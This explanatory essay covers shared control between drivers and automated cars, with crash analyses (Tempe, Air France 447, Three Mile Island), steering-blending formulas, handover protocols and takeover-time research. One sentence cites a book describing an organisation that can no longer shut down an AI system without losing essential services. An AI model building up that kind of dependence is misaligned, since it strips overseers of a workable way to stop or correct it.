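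A designer can look in the diagram for boxes that extend beyond a bar, which show authority without ability. HAVEit, an EU research project, applied this to cars with three modes. In normal driving, both the driver and the car could handle the entire range, but only the driver could change the mode. When a sensor deteriorated, the car's bar became shorter and the most automated mode became unavailable.

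### When 0.8 seconds is too short

Suppose a hazard appears and braking can prevent a crash only if it starts within 0.8 seconds. The driver needs 1.2 seconds to notice the hazard, decide and press the pedal, while the car's software needs 0.2 seconds.

| | Before the hazard | Once the hazard appears |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's ability to prevent a crash | Full | None |
| Driver's legal authority | Full | Full |
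| Most responsibility the rule allows the driver | Full | None |
| Car's ability to prevent a crash | Full | Full |
| Car's control change authority | May suggest | Depends on the designers |

The driver's eyesight, training and brakes are as good as they were a moment ago, but the driver has 0.4 seconds too little time to prevent the crash. Under the rule, the driver is therefore not responsible for failing to prevent it, regardless of who is legally allowed to use the brake.

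The zero applies only to *preventing* the crash. If the car is going at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a driver who starts braking 0.4 seconds too late still reduces the speed at impact to about 34 km/h. The driver can still make the crash less severe, and could share responsibility for its severity. Any judgement about ability therefore needs to specify the task.

The car can't be responsible for the crash itself, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans have. The engineers could be responsible if they were able and allowed to build a car that brakes by itself in such cases. The driver could also still be responsible because of an earlier choice, such as sending a text message that increased the time they needed from 0.7 to 1.2 seconds. If a deer jumped out from behind a hedge, there may be nobody to blame, because the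 rule limits who can be responsible but doesn't guarantee that someone is.

Flemisch's group considered almost the same emergency. The driver would react too slowly, so the designers gave the car permission to switch itself into an emergency mode and take over. The driver kept permission to take control back but no longer had the ability to use it well. The group knew that this mismatch broke its own rule, but accepted it because liability law and regulations at the time required that a driver could always override the car.

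This mismatch seems tolerable, since it breaks the prudent half of the rule but leaves the fair half intact. A startled driver might wrench the wheel in the middle of a correct manoeuvre, but the driver can also override a car that is braking hard for a plastic bag. The mismatch would become unfair if a court took the driver's remaining authority as proof of responsibility. The rule alone can't settle whether a machine should ever be able to refuse an override.

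### How control fails

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved several mismatches between the ability and the authority to control a car, all within six seconds. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo whose human operator had been in charge of it for about 19 minutes.

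The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, METRO Magazine reported, citing the NTSB's findings. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, according to the NTSB.

In that last second the operator had authority without ability. Organisations can end up in the same position even with much more time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that still has the authority to shut down an AI system but has no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards.

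The car had the opposite problem, ability without authority. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking while Uber's own software was driving. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a news report that the Volvo would otherwise have been expected to stop before reaching Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had also programmed their software to hold back any planned braking for one second, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The rule doesn't forbid this. A design can keep authority below ability everywhere and still let someone die because the party that could have acted wasn't allowed to.

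The crash also involved what Flemisch's group calls a *control deficit*, in which the contributions of human and machine add up to less than the task requires. This typically happens when each side leaves the task to the other. KQED, citing the board's preliminary findings, reported that Uber's software relied on an attentive operator to step in. The operator wasn't attentive and braked only after the impact. According to KQED, the system was not designed to alert the driver, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes an alert during the second of suppressed braking, which was too late to help.

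Drivers can also cause a deficit without being careless, by misunderstanding which mode the car is in. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, warn that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart, and that offering every technically possible mode may overload them. Levels of automation are useful to engineers, but drivers experience the modes and the changes between them.

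The reverse of a deficit is a *control surplus*, in which both parties act at once. Flemisch's group considered this less serious in cars, because it mostly annoys the driver and designers can resolve it by giving the driver more control. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, suggests that a surplus can be more serious elsewhere, although the conflict there was between two people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Elish recounts that at one point one pilot was pushing his control stick forward while the other was pulling back. Neither could feel the other's movements through his own stick, and neither knew they were working against each other.

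The main problem on that flight was that the pilots misunderstood the situation, not that they lacked time. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and for more than a minute the pilots could in theory have recovered easily. When one of them correctly lowered the nose, the angle of the wings to the airflow came back into the range that the computer accepted as valid and the stall warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

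### The moral crumple zone

A person who has authority over a system but lacks the ability to control it can still be blamed when it fails. Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a complex system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

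One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the substitute reading was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging problem that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly reported human error. In terms of the rule, the operators had the authority to override the pumps and were held responsible, but they lacked part of the necessary ability because the control room instruments didn't give them the information they needed.

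Aviation law creates a similar risk. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. The pilot's authority and responsibility therefore stay constant, even though their ability to control the aircraft can change from one minute to the next. Elish adds that, under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, so if the pilot then fails, the malfunction can only be attributed to the pilot.

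Elish's claim is about how people perceive blame, especially in the United States, not who is legally liable. It also doesn't apply to every automated system. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

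Some experimental evidence supports the idea. David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, says in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that his colleagues used simulation studies to see how people assign responsibility in automated driving. Participants called the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. Abbink describes the studies only briefly in an interview, without numbers, but his account suggests that explaining a driver's limits to the public may not be enough to stop the blame.

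Elish treats the Tempe crash as a warning about moral crumple zones, and when she wrote, the operator faced possible manslaughter charges. The safety board later found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. So the operator had more control than a typical moral crumple zone, and lost it partly through her own choice. But Uber's managers had removed the second operator from the cars, and they rarely checked recordings of how operators behaved, though they could have. It seems fair to blame her, but not her alone, because Uber had made her attention the last safeguard and then did little to maintain it.

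### Can control be divided into percentages?

The diagram works only if human and machine can each have a share of control, which is often doubtful. Suppose two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile. Saying that each has 50% of the control hides the fact that either can prevent the launch alone but needs the other to cause it. In the Air France cockpit, two pilots using the controls achieved less than one pilot who knew what to do would have.

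Flemisch's group conceded that the division of control within a mode is not precise and that responsibility before an accident can hardly be an exact number, even though lawsuits often end with one. The percentages are best understood as approximations that help designers notice gaps.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) estimates how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for the outcomes. A measure like this could identify an operator who adds nothing to the machine's decisions. It can't determine whether that operator deserves blame, because the operator may have been lazy or may have had no chance to contribute.

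*Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024) uses measurement for a different purpose, to decide how much the human and the machine should each do. It compares their capabilities and, among the workable divisions, picks the one with the largest human contribution. The partner with spare capacity makes up for the other's limits. Because that partner is usually the machine, the paper predicts that the machine will decide how to divide control in most such teams. It does not settle how this would affect human responsibility.

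If authority must never exceed ability, and a machine can assess a person's current ability fastest, then the rule favours giving control change authority to the machine. That conflicts with any hope that the rule would keep people in charge. The person could lose control because of a faulty measurement and have no time to dispute it. Methods for handing over control can reduce this danger, but somebody still has to decide whose estimate of the person's ability counts.

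### Who knows what the driver could have done?

Ability is also hard to establish in advance. On 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on his Tesla's Autopilot in Florida. About ten seconds later a lorry pulled out in front of him, and the car drove under its trailer and killed him. Abbink argues that one can't hold drivers responsible if they don't have enough time to regain control. But whether Banner had enough time depends on when he could first have seen the lorry and how alert one expects a driver to be just after switching on such a system. Investigators can try to reconstruct this after a crash, but the designers had to make an assumption about it beforehand.

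Automation itself can also change people's ability to control a system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that drivers may lose skill when the car does most of the driving, and that some people speed when they have steering assistance. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, monitoring systems more than controlling the plane. A designer who measures ability only at launch may therefore leave people with more authority and responsibility than they can still handle.

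It would help to use different standards before and after an accident. Designers deciding how much to rely on drivers should assume the ability that nearly all drivers will have on a bad day, including those who have stopped paying attention. People deciding whether to blame a driver should ask what that driver could have done with reasonable care. By these standards, Uber relied too heavily on its operator, and the operator was also at fault. These verdicts seem compatible, which is an advantage of using two standards rather than arguing about a single correct reaction time.

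### People who decide beforehand

Drivers and operators rarely choose how much authority they have. Engineers set it when they design the modes, and military commanders set it when they decide where and for how long a weapon may operate.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, includes such earlier decisions in its account of human control. It uses six dimensions that a NATO team developed. A person needs freedom of choice, a way to influence the system, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the capacity to predict what it will do. The influence can come from limits set in advance.

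Flemisch's group put most of these under ability. A single concept makes a simpler rule, but the longer list is more useful for finding the fault. If operators lack time, an earlier warning may help. If they don't understand the system, extra time won't resolve their confusion, and they need training or a better display.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of meaningful human control in the military with one of command. It argues that there is always a chain of responsibility, so it is wrong to pretend that no human made a decision. This is a fair reply to people who treat an autonomous weapon as if nobody had sent it. But a chain of command establishes who had authority, and under the rule, ability matters too. A general who approves a weapon without understanding it is in much the same position as the driver with one second left, except that the general had time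 to find out more.

### From the driver's seat to society

In their 2024 chapter, Flemisch and colleagues extended the framework to include these other people. They borrowed the *bow-tie diagram* that the chemical industry uses to analyse accidents. The diagram places a critical event at the knot in the middle, what led up to it on the left, and what people can do about the consequences on the right.

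They added larger layers around the human and the machine for linked systems, organisations, societies and the Earth as a whole. Direct control happens in the middle, while people can still react to what is happening. It can cross several layers, as when a president in the White House Situation Room can call off a raid while it is under way. Prior control comes from the left, for example through rules of engagement that soldiers learn long before they use them.

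Under the expanded rule, people need *autonomy* as well as ability and authority, because someone whose efforts others can easily overpower has influence at most. *Accountability* comes last and applies only to people who had enough of the other three. Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish effective control from meaningful control. For example, a drug dealer may have very effective control over an attack dog, but that doesn't make it acceptable to anyone else.

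In the Tempe crash, this rule shifts attention from the final second to the months before it. Uber's managers and engineers had time to reconsider the disabled brakes and the missing second operator. Arizona's transport department, whose oversight of the tests the safety board found insufficient, also had time to act. None of them could have saved Herzberg once the car was a second away, but they had earlier been much more able to prevent the crash than the operator was in that second, so the rule allows us to hold them much more responsible.

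The bow-tie can't be used to calculate how much responsibility each person bears. Flemisch and colleagues describe it as a rough map of causes, and it assigns no weights to the people on it. This matters most when many people each have a little ability and authority, as with the programmers and executives behind the Therac-25. The rule sets a separate limit on each person's responsibility, and nothing ensures that these limits add up to full responsibility for the harm.

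## How can a person and a machine share control?

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software drove and the operator had to step in if it made a mistake. This is *traded control*, in which person and machine take turns. In *shared control*, they work on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in the 1970s while working on underwater robots.

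Traded control lets people attend to other things, but they may be slow to take over again when needed. Shared control keeps them involved, but the person and the machine can work against each other.

In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) define shared control more narrowly, as continuous interaction between a person and a machine on a task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. A lane-departure alarm doesn't qualify because it only helps the driver notice something, nor does stability control when it makes corrections too fast for any driver. By this definition, a person can't share a task that is too fast for any human, even with a full set of controls, but can still share other parts of the job.

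### Layers of a task

Driving has a *strategic* layer (which route to take), a *tactical* layer (whether to overtake now) and an *operational* layer (steering and braking from moment to moment). A person and a machine can divide control differently at each layer. With adaptive cruise control, for instance, the driver chooses the following distance and the car maintains it.

In *Special issue on shared and cooperative control*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) compare the layers to a spear, with shared control at the operational layer as the tip and cooperation on manoeuvres and plans as the shaft. They add a fourth layer for communication about the cooperation, such as who is steering.

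The higher layers usually leave more time. Someone who can't help with the steering may still be able to veto a manoeuvre if the machine announces it early enough. Abbink and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair controlled through brain signals, which has to show which way it is about to turn in time for the user to overrule it.

### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share the steering is to combine two commands in set proportions:

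u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_machine

Here u is the steering angle the car carries out, u_human and u_machine are the angles the driver and the machine choose, and α is the machine's share, from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully automatic). Engineers call this *input mixing*.

A person and a machine can share control well if their contributions don't conflict. Researchers have tried this in heart surgery, where a robot moves the instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon operates using an image in which the heart appears still. The surgeon doesn't need to feel the robot's movements.

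But suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. The driver steers 10° to the left (−10°), the machine steers 5° to the right (+5°), and α is 0.7:

u = 0.3 × (−10°) + 0.7 × (+5°) = +0.5°

The car drives almost straight into an obstacle that either of them might have avoided alone.

A different α may not help. If the car needs at least 4° in either direction to get past, every value between 0.4 and about 0.93 leads to a crash. The driver could turn further, but with α at 0.7 they would have to reach −25° before the car steered −4°. They can't easily know this, because input mixing hides the machine's contribution unless the designers add feedback.

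Abbink and colleagues object that input mixing gives the machine final authority over steering. Under the formula, this is strictly true only if α is 1 or the machine adjusts its command to cancel the driver's. But a driver has little control in practice if they have half a second to discover that a 10° turn contributes only 3°.

Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, also warn that when the driver steers one way and the machine the other, averaging the two can be fatal. They propose *arbitration*, a structured negotiation in which driver and machine reach one clear decision. Their design has separate modules for the manoeuvre and the exact path, and a "coupling valve" that merges the control commands. Blending the commands is much safer once both have settled on the same direction. Negotiation takes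 time, however, so designers also need a rule for who prevails when there is no time to negotiate.

### Feeling the machine push

In *haptic* shared control, the machine pushes on the wheel, pedal or stick that the person is using. The person feels the push and can follow or resist it.

A simple model treats the machine as a spring attached to the steering wheel:

T = K · (θ_machine − θ)

T is the machine's torque (turning force), θ is the wheel's actual angle, θ_machine is the angle the machine is steering towards, and K is the stiffness of the spring. The further the driver turns the wheel away from the machine's angle, the harder it pushes back.

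Suppose the stiffness K is 0.2 newton metres per degree. To hold the wheel at −10° while the machine steers towards +5°, the driver has to overcome 0.2 × 15 = 3 newton metres. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that takes 15 newtons at the rim, about the weight of a litre and a half of water. If K is five times as high, it takes 75 newtons, which a frail or startled driver might not manage in time. The driver has the same permission to steer in both cases, but using it is harder when the wheel is stiffer. Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority.

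The driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring. If they have stiffness K_h around the angle the driver is aiming for, and one ignores the forces from the road, the wheel settles at:

θ = (K_h · θ_human + K · θ_machine) / (K_h + K)

This is the blending formula again, with α = K / (K_h + K), so haptic shared control can also steer a compromise course into an obstacle. But the driver can feel the disagreement and lower α by tensing their arms. If α starts at 0.7 and the driver's arms become five times as stiff, the wheel moves from +0.5° to about −5°, enough to clear the obstacle.

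Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) note in *Haptic shared control* that design guidelines commonly say people should interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority. In the spring model, keeping final authority requires a cap on T that even a weak driver can overcome. This cap also limits how much the machine can help a driver who is about to steer into a motorcyclist.

Stiffness can also vary with the situation. One surgical robot lets the surgeon guide the cutting tool by hand and resists only when the tool starts to leave the planned area. For the tactical layer, Abbink and colleagues similarly suggest an indicator lever that stiffens when changing lanes would be a mistake.

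### Does it work when the machine is wrong?

For a long time, researchers mostly compared shared control with manual control, on tasks they had designed the machine for. Abbink and colleagues, who had often used this approach themselves, admitted in 2018 that it was rather self-confirming. They hoped shared control would avoid many of the problems of traded control, but said solid evidence was lacking.

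George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two when the automation failed. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

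After one manual run, each driver did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. At some point in every automated run, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning. Under traded control, the machine gave up control as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, which is about one newton of force at the rim of a typical wheel. It began to take control back once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

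With shared control, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), their strongest push on the wheel was weaker (by 0.57), and they had slightly more time to spare in their closest call with the motorcyclist (by 0.35). The experiment did not show that shared control made the driving smoother or reduced the conflict between the driver's and the machine's forces.

The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how the team measured it. With shared control, the team counted a reaction as beginning when the driver's force conflicted with the machine's, while with traded control it began when the driver gained authority over the wheel. The traded system also lacked audible warnings and takeover requests, which might have narrowed the gap in failures the car could detect. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old, came from a university community, and knew that the automation might fail.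 George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

Their most worrying result is that drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This may be because late reactions require larger corrections, which make people more aware of their own influence. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when their steering conflicted less with the car's, although the car was following a recorded path and couldn't adapt to anyone. Designers therefore shouldn't use a driver's sense of control as evidence that the driver could prevent a crash.

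Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared a haptic accelerator pedal with adaptive cruise control on busy expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. The cruise control switched off below 40 miles per hour, and drivers had to brake whenever the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. They preferred the haptic pedal, mainly because having to switch the cruise control off and on again annoyed them. This is a good reason to avoid frequent handovers in heavy traffic, but the drivers' preference doesn't show which system is safer.

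### When the support disappears

After using the support, people may drive worse without it than if they had never had it. George and colleagues tested manual driving only at the start, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. Abbink and colleagues warn that people can become too dependent on haptic guidance. Fixed-strength guidance may also impair learning, because the person practises with a wheel that responds differently from an unassisted one.

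Losing skills to assistance doesn't seem inevitable. In the special issue that Flemisch and colleagues introduce, Wada presents a haptic parking system to show that drivers can develop their skills while receiving assistance. But parking is slow and leaves room for error, so it is unclear whether the same approach would preserve the skills people need in an emergency.

Support can also stop suddenly in the middle of a manoeuvre. A driver who is pushing against 3 newton metres of torque when the resistance disappears is likely to turn the wheel too far. Participants in the simulator complained about overshooting and the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

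### A handover in five steps

The HAVEit project wanted to prevent the car from letting go before the driver was steering. Its engineers used *interlocked* transitions, in which the party that starts a handover must have clear information that the other has completed it. If the car is approaching a situation it can't handle, the handover goes as follows:

1. The car informs the driver in advance, while it is still able to drive.
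2. It asks the driver to take over, and the alarms escalate if nothing happens.
3. It looks for evidence that the driver has done so, such as hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a less automated mode.
4. Once it has this evidence, it releases control.
5. If it can't hand over in time, it carries out a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which means that it brings itself to a safe stop and stays there until the driver takes over.

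The car never treats the driver's silence as consent, but it has to reserve enough time to stop. Suppose it is travelling at 100 km/h and detects a problem 300 metres ahead, almost 11 seconds away. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes 193 metres, so the driver has less than 4 seconds to respond before the car must start braking. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would give the driver about 9 seconds but increase the danger from traffic behind. If the car's sensors fail suddenly, it may be unable to brake safely at either rate.

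The evidence in step 3 is also limited. Hands on the wheel show that the driver can physically steer, but not that they have understood the traffic around them, so a driver who grabs the wheel in a panic would pass the test.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes the first seconds after a driver takes over as a period of rapid mental change and increased risk. To model this period, the researchers recorded people's steering, braking and acceleration 60 times a second in a full-size simulator.

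*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes a gradual transfer, in which the driver's share of control depends partly on how well they are driving. In simulated lane changes, the car followed its path more accurately and was more stable than with conventional methods. The tests did not include human drivers, who might behave less predictably than simulated ones. If a gradual transfer uses the simple blending formula, α also passes through the whole range in which opposite commands send the car into the obstacle as it falls from 1 to 0.

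### Who starts the handover?

In HAVEit, the car could start handing control to the driver if its surroundings became too difficult or if it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could take more control only if it had to brake in an emergency or if the driver ignored escalating alarms.

Giving a drowsy driver more to do was meant to bring them back into the task they were responsible for. The interlock kept control with the car until the driver responded. Drivers who tested these handovers understood and accepted them well.

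Baltzer and colleagues describe a prototype called H-Mode, named after the relationship between a horse and its rider, in which drivers can change how much control they have themselves. They can take more control by pressing a button or tightening their grip. A looser grip gives the car more control, and on suitable roads they can let go completely. In an emergency, they can override the car by steering, braking or accelerating hard. If they press the button for the least automated mode with their hands off the wheel, the car warns them and holds back the change.

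Changing grip is faster than looking for a button, and Baltzer and colleagues consider it intuitive because people use more force when they want more influence. But a frightened driver may tighten their grip without meaning to take control.

A person who starts a handover usually has a reason for it and is already paying attention. When the machine starts one, the person may be doing something else and has to work out what is wrong. A machine can monitor its own limits continuously, but this helps only with problems it detects. The simulated car that steered towards the motorcyclist never issued a takeover request. A safe design therefore needs both kinds of handover, and it shouldn't rely on the car's requests to get the driver to look up.

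Abbink and colleagues make a similar distinction. They favour traded control when the machine can reliably identify every situation that requires a person and give enough notice. When conditions can change quickly and take the machine beyond what its designers planned for, they expect shared control to be safer.

### With a second or less to go

An interlocked handover can work with ten seconds' notice if the driver can grasp the traffic situation again in that time. With one or two seconds, there is hardly time for a warning, a request and a check. Haptic shared control is more promising then, because the driver already has their hands on the wheel and can feel the car's steering change. The simulator results suggest this too, although the drivers knew they might have to intervene.

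People usually can't make a deliberate correction in a fraction of a second. A tutorial from the engineering society IEEE SMC, *Designing and Evaluating Shared Control Systems* (2015), puts the delay in visual feedback at more than 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. Arms already holding the wheel can resist a push sooner, but they resist a correct swerve as well as a wrong one, and the driver has no time to tell which it is. If a crash is that close, the only workable arrangement may be for the car to brake by itself, as HAVEit's emergency mode did.

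People can still share control with a machine in such a situation if it helps them before the emergency starts. Saito and Raksincharoensak studied haptic guidance for elderly drivers when a pedestrian steps out from a blind spot. The guidance is based on predicted risk, so it can begin before the pedestrian appears.

A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 14 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, a driver going 30 km/h can stop in time without help from the car.

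## How long does a person need to take back control?

When an automated car signals them to take over, drivers in experiments take about 2.7 seconds on average to start steering or braking. Averages for particular situations range from under a second to almost 20 seconds, and some of the fastest responses are dangerous. Whether a driver is fast enough depends on how much time the situation leaves.

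### Working out the time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign that someone needs to intervene to the last moment at which intervening can still work. Everything the person and the machine have to do must fit into it:

notice + understand + choose + act + machine's response ≤ time budget

The machine's response includes, for example, the delay between pressing the brake pedal and the brakes reaching full force.

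Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h and asks the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would hit a crashed lorry. It covers 36.1 metres a second, so the lorry is about 253 metres away. But the driver has less than 7 seconds, because the car also needs room to stop. If T is the time to collision at constant speed, v the speed and a the deceleration, full braking has to start within:

T − v / (2a)

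If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the driver has 7 − 36.1/16, or about 4.7 seconds, to start braking. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the driver has 2.5 seconds. Swerving may take less room, but the driver first has to check whether the next lane is free.

If the car has already slowed to 80 km/h when it detects the lorry from the same 253 metres, its driver has 10 seconds instead of 4.7 to start braking hard on a dry road.

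The same calculation applies to missile defence. A missile 20 kilometres away that flies at 700 metres per second arrives in about 29 seconds. Suppose the ship's radar needs 5 seconds to establish a reliable track and the launcher needs 2 seconds to fire. The interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and should hit the missile 5 kilometres from the ship, so its flight takes 5 seconds. The missile reaches that point after 21.4 seconds, which leaves the crew 21.4 − 5 − 2 − 5 = 9.4 seconds to decide whether the contact is hostile and give the order. If the interceptor misses, the missile is about 7 seconds from the ship. The figures for the ship are invented, but a real crew would also have much less than 29 seconds.

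### Five seconds or seven

Researchers who study takeovers usually measure the time budget up to the collision, so it includes the time the car needs to stop or swerve. Many use 7 seconds, following an experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues reported in *Take over!* (2013).

Gold's team put 32 BMW employees in a simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch the road unless it alerted them, and gave them a visually demanding task to do on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident in their lane, and a tone and an icon signalled that they should take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit it, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

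Drivers given 5 seconds' warning started braking after 2.06 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds started after 3.10. At 120 km/h, a driver with 5 seconds' warning has to start full braking within about 2.9 seconds to stop in time, so the average driver in the 5-second group had less than a second to spare.

The drivers who had to take over also drove worse than those who had been driving all along. With 5 seconds to take over, their peak acceleration (which includes braking and swerving) averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, compared with 2.9 for the manual drivers. With 7 seconds, it was 5.7 compared with 1.8. Most did not look over their shoulder to check the blind spot, so they could have hit a car there. In the 5-second group, three overwhelmed drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

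The groups were small: the final analysis included 28 drivers who used automation and 13 who drove manually. The difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that 7 seconds can be too short than that 7 seconds is much safer than 5.

### Hands on the wheel

Takeover times are confusing partly because researchers stop measuring at different points. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

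Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because the time people take to get physically ready hardly varies between situations and so is a poor guide to how difficult a takeover is. A designer who measures only how long drivers take to put their hands on the wheel could get much the same result on an empty road as in heavy traffic.

Neither hands on the wheel nor a deliberate input proves that the driver has understood the situation. Designers also need to measure how well people drive after taking back control, including how hard they brake, whether they check the next lane and how close they come to a collision.

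### When there is no hurry

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied ordinary handovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to resume control. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading the newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

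The driver who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to rush, because nothing was about to happen, and might have taken back control faster in an emergency. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they are doing.

Giving everyone only 7 seconds would still be a mistake, even though drivers can respond that quickly in an emergency. Eriksson warned that people might then swerve or brake harshly during routine handovers. Such reactions can be justified in an emergency to avoid a crash, but on a quiet motorway they create a new danger.

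### The evidence from 129 studies

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study in which drivers had a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

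| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long instead of short time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds faster |

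The results for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

A short takeover time isn't a good goal in itself, as the first row shows. People with more time use some of it to look around and sit properly, which makes them slower but probably safer. Zhang and colleagues recommend using better sensors or communication between vehicles to give drivers enough time, and banning handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

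The numbers are biased in several ways. Only five of the studies used real cars, and people may respond less urgently in a simulator because they aren't in danger. Many participants did more than one takeover, and practice made them faster. Leaving out drivers who never reacted makes the averages too low. Zhang and colleagues also warned against using their analysis to set a safe time budget, because collision risk depends on the extreme cases, not the average.

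### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers take back control fairly quickly but a few take much longer. A time budget based on the average is too short for those few, who are the most likely to crash.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), the preprint of the 2026 review, reports results from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues. In medium traffic, young drivers with no other task needed an average of 3.32 seconds to take back control, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.44 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about one driver in 20 would need more than 6 seconds and one in 100 more than 8.

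The cars in that experiment were travelling at 120 km/h, 7 seconds from a collision. By the formula above, a driver whose car could brake at 8 metres per second squared had to start full braking within about 4.9 seconds. Under the log-normal assumption, about one driver in eight would miss that deadline, although some could still swerve. The average driver would meet it with more than 1.5 seconds to spare.

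So the designer has to decide how many drivers it is acceptable to give too little time. If the time allowed is enough for 99% of drivers, and a million drivers each get one such request, 10,000 of them will be too slow. The curve also can't predict the most extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### What newer studies add

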